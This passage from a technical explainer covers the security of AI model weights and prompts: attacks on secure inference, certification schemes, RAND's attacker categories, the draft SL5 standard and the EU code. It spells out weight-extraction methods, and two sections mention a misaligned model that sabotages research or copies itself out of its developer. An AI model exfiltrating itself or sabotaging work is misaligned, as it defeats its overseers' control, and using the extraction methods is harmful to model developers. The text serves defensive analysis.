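Security under IND-CPA-D doesn't rule out this attack, because the IND-CPA-D attacker sees decryptions only of honestly computed results, while the server here submits ciphertexts it has manipulated. However, the IND-CPA-D attacker sees whole decrypted results, and this server sees only one bit at a time. Since each attacker can do something the other can't, a service may have to defend against both.

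Noise flooding doesn't help much. To hide a 4 from a client that accepts numbers up to 1, the added noise would have to be at least 3, and the client would then also reject many honest results. Bian and colleagues recommend that clients respond the same way whether or not the check succeeds. If that isn't possible, a client can limit and monitor rejections for each key. With an ordinary key, the client would reject about 60% of the server's queries, which should be easy to notice. The client can't detect the attack by looking for repeated ciphertexts, because the server adds a fresh encryption of 0 to each query. The server can also hide a query inside an honest result.

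A design could also require the server to prove that it ran the agreed computation. Brzuska and colleagues define a stronger security game for such designs and prove that several of them satisfy it. They caution that these designs may not be efficient for every computation, though they might be for narrow classes. Inference with a fixed model could be one such class.

### Clients who break the rules

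A developer may also need to keep the weights from its customers. In secure multi-party inference, a customer's computer and the developer's server run the model together without the developer seeing the prompt or the customer seeing the weights. Many of these protocols assume a semi-honest customer, who follows the protocol but may try to learn about the weights from the messages it receives.

Confidential inference protocols often split each intermediate number into two random-looking shares, one for the customer and one for the server. With a modulus of 97, the number 7 could be split into 40 for the customer and 64 for the server, since 40 + 64 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 97. Neither party can work out the 7 from its own share. But a malicious customer can enter 43 instead of 40 in the next step, which changes the hidden number to 10 without the server noticing.

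This lets the customer bypass most of the model. Suppose the last layer computes 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 1, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs. The customer subtracts a large number from the share of each ReLU input, so that h₁ and h₂ both become 0 and the model outputs 1. In another run, the customer also adds 1 to the share of h₁, and the model outputs 4. Doing the same with h₂ instead gives −1. These three runs reveal the weights, 3 and −2. The customer can then move on to the previous layer.

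A semi-honest customer can choose only the prompt, so they have no direct control over h₁ and h₂. To learn the weights, they would need a slower method, such as extraction attacks that search for the points where neurons switch. A protocol can therefore limit a semi-honest customer to the black-box baseline and still reveal far more to a malicious one.

Muse, a protocol published in 2021, is meant to stop this malicious customer. It attaches secret check values to the customer's shares, so a customer who changes a share can't continue the computation. It still assumes the server is semi-honest.

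Even with Muse, a malicious customer can still do anything that black-box access to the model allows. Narasimhan notes that someone who chooses queries based on earlier answers can often work out the function that produced them, and demonstrates this on a linear model. Eleven exact answers are enough to calculate all the weights of a linear model with ten inputs.

Two hospitals that run a model together under a contract might reasonably assume that both are semi-honest. A company that sells access to thousands of customers it has never met can't assume that all of them are, because a single customer with modified software can steal the weights.

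## From adversary model to certificate

A hospital that wants to send patient notes to a hosted model can't repeat the proofs and attacks behind the developer's security claims, so it has to rely on someone else's judgment. An evaluator, usually an independent laboratory, puts that judgment in writing as a certificate. The evaluator names the exact product version, describes the environment, states which attackers it considered, and sets an expiry date.

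A proof or a test doesn't supply these details. A proof that AES-GCM keeps files confidential remains true, but no longer applies to a product once a software update makes the product reuse a nonce. A team that fails to break into a server in a guarded building has learned little about how secure the same server would be in a shared building.

A certificate also differs from a developer's own claim and from a legal duty. RAND's 2024 report on model weights notes that several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published policies that set required safeguards according to a model's capabilities. The developer writes the policy and, unless it lets outsiders check, also judges its own compliance. When comparing these policies, it helps to look at which attackers each one excludes, especially insiders and states. A legal duty applies whether or not the product is certified, and a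 regulator can find that a certified product breaks the law.

### What existing certificates cover

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard, also used in Canada, for cryptographic modules, which are the devices or programs that hold keys and encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test a specific version of a module, and a joint US-Canadian government programme issues a validation that normally lasts five years. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 adds stronger defences against someone who opens the device, and Level 4 adds protection against attacks using extreme temperatures or voltages.

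The validation covers only the module. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of the edited access policy, a Level 3 module could keep the key safe and still decrypt the weights for the attacker, because the instruction to decrypt would be valid.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor states the product version, the threats and the assumptions about the product's environment. A laboratory then looks for attacks, and a national body issues the certificate. If the vendor assumes that nobody has physical access to the hardware, attacks that require such access don't count against the product.

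Evaluators decide how strong an attacker has to be by giving points for five factors. In version 3.1 of the method, *time* ranges from 0 points (a day or less) to 19 (more than six months), *expertise* from 0 (a layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert), and *knowledge* of the product from 0 (public information) to 11 (its most closely guarded secrets). *Opportunity* ranges from 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (access that is hard to get), and *equipment* from 0 (standard tools) to 9 (several custom-built ones). The total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

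The table applies this method to a memory-bus attack like TEE.fail. The scores are illustrative and assume that the attacker repeats a published attack.

| Factor | Data-centre operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to two weeks | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 22 (High) |

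Both attackers use the same cheap equipment. The only difference is that the operator controls the guards and locks. A product that must resist attackers up to the Moderate band would therefore pass if the evaluator considered only outsiders, and fail if the evaluator also counted the operator as an attacker.

An outsider can avoid the locks by buying a second-hand server, if the model owner's key server accepts any genuine processor. The buyer has unlimited access to the machine, so extracting its attestation key scores 12, the same as for the operator. An evaluator should publish all five scores, because the hospital can't tell from the total of 22 that ten of the points depend on a locked door.

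### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND's 2024 report combines money, skill, staff and access into a single scale of five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full definitions and applies the same scale to the know-how behind AI models.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
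|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
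| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have much less money but significant access. RAND grouped them with criminal hackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly. A developer that has defended itself only against hackers therefore can't claim to be secure against OC3.

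Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the level of protection needed against the category with the same number. To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible 38 methods of attack are for each category. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker categories than about the two strongest, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that their lists of measures for each level are not a complete standard, so an evaluator can't certify a company only by checking for the listed measures.

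RAND chose a single scale so that developers and policymakers could match more capable models to stronger security. Each category of attacker can, by definition, do everything the weaker ones can, but the owner of a small data centre doesn't fit this scale because they may have an OC2 budget but permanent access to the servers. An OC1 attacker could afford the memory-bus equipment but has no way to reach the machine. RAND advises readers to pick the category that fits best and adjust for any differences. A certificate should state those differences.

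The feasibility estimates are also for a single operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. RAND says the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same company. A one-year certificate should therefore state how many attempts the evaluator expects that year.

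### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level, SL5, into specific requirements. They belong to a task force of AI developers, data-centre operators, chip makers and government representatives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute states that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. The preliminary draft of the standard, from March 2026, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

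The attacker is RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research and whose models are worth more inside the company than as a product for customers.

The draft therefore calls for separating the whole network from the internet. Within the network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and signed code and are each confined to a single building. Nobody may enter the protected rooms alone, and operations on the weights need two people's approval. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out of the building.

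A physical limit on outgoing data makes it harder to steal the weights even if other measures fail. At 1 megabit per second, copying a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 185 days. Copying a 50-kilobyte document describing a new training method would take less than half a second. The limit protects weights much better than ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that ideas can also leak through a short conversation.

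For connections between buildings, the draft requires encryption devices validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the second-highest level. It also requires two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether such connections can withstand a state attacker. This is a good reason not to treat the validation level as a security level, since the laboratory tests the device against fixed requirements and doesn't simulate an attacker with a billion dollars to spend.

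The draft also requires AI chips to protect data from physical attacks and from a compromised host computer. Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement, because their makers exclude physical attacks and NVIDIA's GPUs still depend on a processor's TEE. The research design Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the processor.

Thiergart and colleagues also consider a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They call this a distinct form of insider threat. Many of the defences against states would also hinder such a model. The limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever sends it, and the draft confines experiments run by AI models to restricted environments outside the enclaves. But background checks and contracts have no effect on a model, and the first version contains no measures specific to this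 threat. An evaluator certifying a company against OC5 under this draft would therefore have to assess the threat separately.

The draft doesn't yet support independent certification. It adapts US government rules for secure rooms, but lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve the building. It also covers only some of the necessary controls, which are written as additions to a catalogue published by NIST, a US government agency. NIST is preparing its own additions for AI systems and was still collecting comments on an outline in early 2026.

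A company that serves customers over the internet couldn't follow the draft as written, because the network it specifies has no outside connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a separate SL5 design for serving models, with devices that let data pass in only one direction and mathematically verified communication rules. The design's drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software.

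### The EU's security goal

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 6.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires developers who sign the code to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their protections are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take into account the models' current and expected capabilities.

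The measure requires a named attacker but doesn't set a minimum budget or skill level for that attacker. It doesn't mention states, although a developer who expects a state to attack would have to name that state. Two companies could therefore both follow the measure while one plans for criminals and the other for an intelligence service.

The code's appendix is more specific about unreleased weights, listing encryption with at least 256-bit security, keys stored in a dedicated security chip, and attested TEEs "as appropriate". Developers should also restrict access to data centres and have them inspected for unauthorised people or devices. These inspections could reveal equipment on a memory bus. The appendix treats a model that copies itself out or sabotages work as an insider threat, and lists isolated environments as a defence. A developer can replace a listed measure if it explains how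 the alternative achieves the same objective.

Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how its protections meet the goal. The code names RAND's 2024 report as guidance that developers can compare themselves with. The code also calls for independent security reviews if a developer lacks the expertise to check its own protections, but it doesn't require an outside body to certify every model.

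The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, it lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The exemption is reasonable for preventing misuse, because an attacker can already download a better model. But a company might still want to protect an exempt model for commercial reasons, and the exemption doesn't mean that customers' prompts are safe.

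Following the code is voluntary, and its objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* state that doing so isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. The legal duty comes from the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

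### How attacker classes age

An evaluator who writes "secure against OC3" relies on an estimate of what OC3 attackers can do, which changes over time. At the earlier price of about $170,000, an evaluator might have counted memory-bus equipment as custom-built, which scores 7 instead of 4. The operator's total would then have been 15 (Moderate) and the outsider's 25 (Beyond High). The cheaper equipment moved both down a band, though the protected server had not changed.

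Publication also reduces the skill an attack requires, because later attackers can copy what the first ones had to invent. Attackers who already have the tools also spend less. RAND points out that one more attack costs a state much less than the full cost of developing it. A certificate based on the cost of developing an attack can therefore be too optimistic.

AI systems may speed this up. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* raises the concern that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. Suppose an operation needs ten specialists for three months at $15,000 each per month. The labour costs $450,000, which only OC3 and above can afford. If AI systems did 90% of this work and cost $5,000 to run, the total would be $50,000, only five times OC2's limit. If an AI system also let a proficient operator do the work of an expert in the memory-bus attack, the score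 would fall from 12 to 9, which is in the Basic band.

Tests of AI systems on simulated company networks, such as those run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, can show part of this change. If a system completes an attack that used to take specialists days, evaluators should assume that less skilled attackers can do the same on similar networks. But success in a simulation doesn't show that the system can steal a model's weights. The simulated network may have no staff who notice and respond to an intruder, and a real thief also has to reach the weights while they are readable and move terabytes of data out unnoticed. An AI system can't attach a device to a server by itself, although it could help a person analyse the traffic the device records.

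For these reasons, a certificate should list the attacker's abilities as well as the category, and it should end early if those abilities change. The EU code similarly requires a developer to update its report if it has good reason to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Because of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, the evaluator should also state how long the encryption of stored weights is expected to hold.

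### A sample certificate

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a public model and serves it from a data centre that belongs to another company. The details here are invented. The certificate begins with four entries:

- *Product:* version 3.2 of the model, one build of the server program identified by its hash, and named processor, GPU and firmware versions.
- *Environment:* one building, where two people must be present whenever someone opens a server, and where the key server accepts only that building's chip IDs.
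- *Evaluator:* an independent laboratory that had the source code, the public base model and eight weeks to adapt its attacks.
- *Term:* 12 months. The encryption of the stored weights should hold for at least ten years.

The evaluator then lists a separate attacker for each part.

| Part | Attacker considered | Result | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | An OC4 group that has copied the encrypted files | Could not read them or change them unnoticed | Anyone who can make the key service decrypt |
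| Weights in use | OC3 hackers who control the server's operating system | Learned no more than the model's answers reveal | Anyone who can attach a device to the server |
| Prompts | Remote administrators at the data centre, and the developer's staff | Could not read prompts or answers | Anyone who can attach a device to the server |
| Watermark | A user with one long answer and no detector, who changes up to 10% of the words | Removed the watermark less than 5% of the time | Users who rephrase the text with another model, and forgers |

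The last column matters most to a hospital that doesn't trust the data centre. The company's owner could attach a device to a server, so the certificate doesn't show that patient notes are safe from the owner. The two-person rule helps only if at least one of the two is honest. For the certificate to cover the owner, the developer would need hardware that resists physical attacks, or regular inspections by someone else.

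If the developer also worries about customers who train copies of the model, the evaluator should add a row with the number of queries allowed and the accuracy of the best copy the evaluator could train.

The certificate expires early if the developer changes the server program, if researchers publish a cheaper attack on the hardware, or if the data centre changes hands. A new detector or a better rewriting model could invalidate the watermark's row in the certificate without affecting the others. If the security proof for a part relies on an idealised component, the evaluator should retest the real component whenever it changes.

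### Why the parts don't add up to one level

A single rating, such as "SL3", could mislead customers, although a sales department would probably prefer one. The watermark holds only against users who make small edits, so taking the lowest result would give the whole service a very low score and wrongly make it look unsuitable for a hospital that doesn't care about watermarks. Taking the highest result would be worse, because strong encryption of the stored files would hide the risk to prompts. An average would have both problems.

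The rows also depend on one another. The evaluator found that an OC4 group couldn't read the stored files, but excluded anyone who could make the key service decrypt them. The data centre's owner could extract an attestation key from an approved server in the building, use it to get the decryption key for the weights, and sell the decryption key to the group that copied the files. Neither has to defeat the protection tested against the other. Once the group has decrypted the weights, it can also run the model without adding a watermark, so the claim in the last row fails too.

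Even if the evaluator gave each part a probability of lasting the year, those four figures wouldn't determine the probability that all four last. Suppose each part has a 95% chance. If failures are independent, the probability that all four last is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It could be as high as 95% if one weakness would break all four at once, and it is 80% if no two parts ever fail together. None of these figures shows whether patients' notes or the developer's weights are at risk.

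Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept different levels within a single company. In their example, a developer aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The developer in the sample could likewise aim for a higher level for prompts than for the watermark. Each customer could then check the row that matters to them and the attackers that row excludes.
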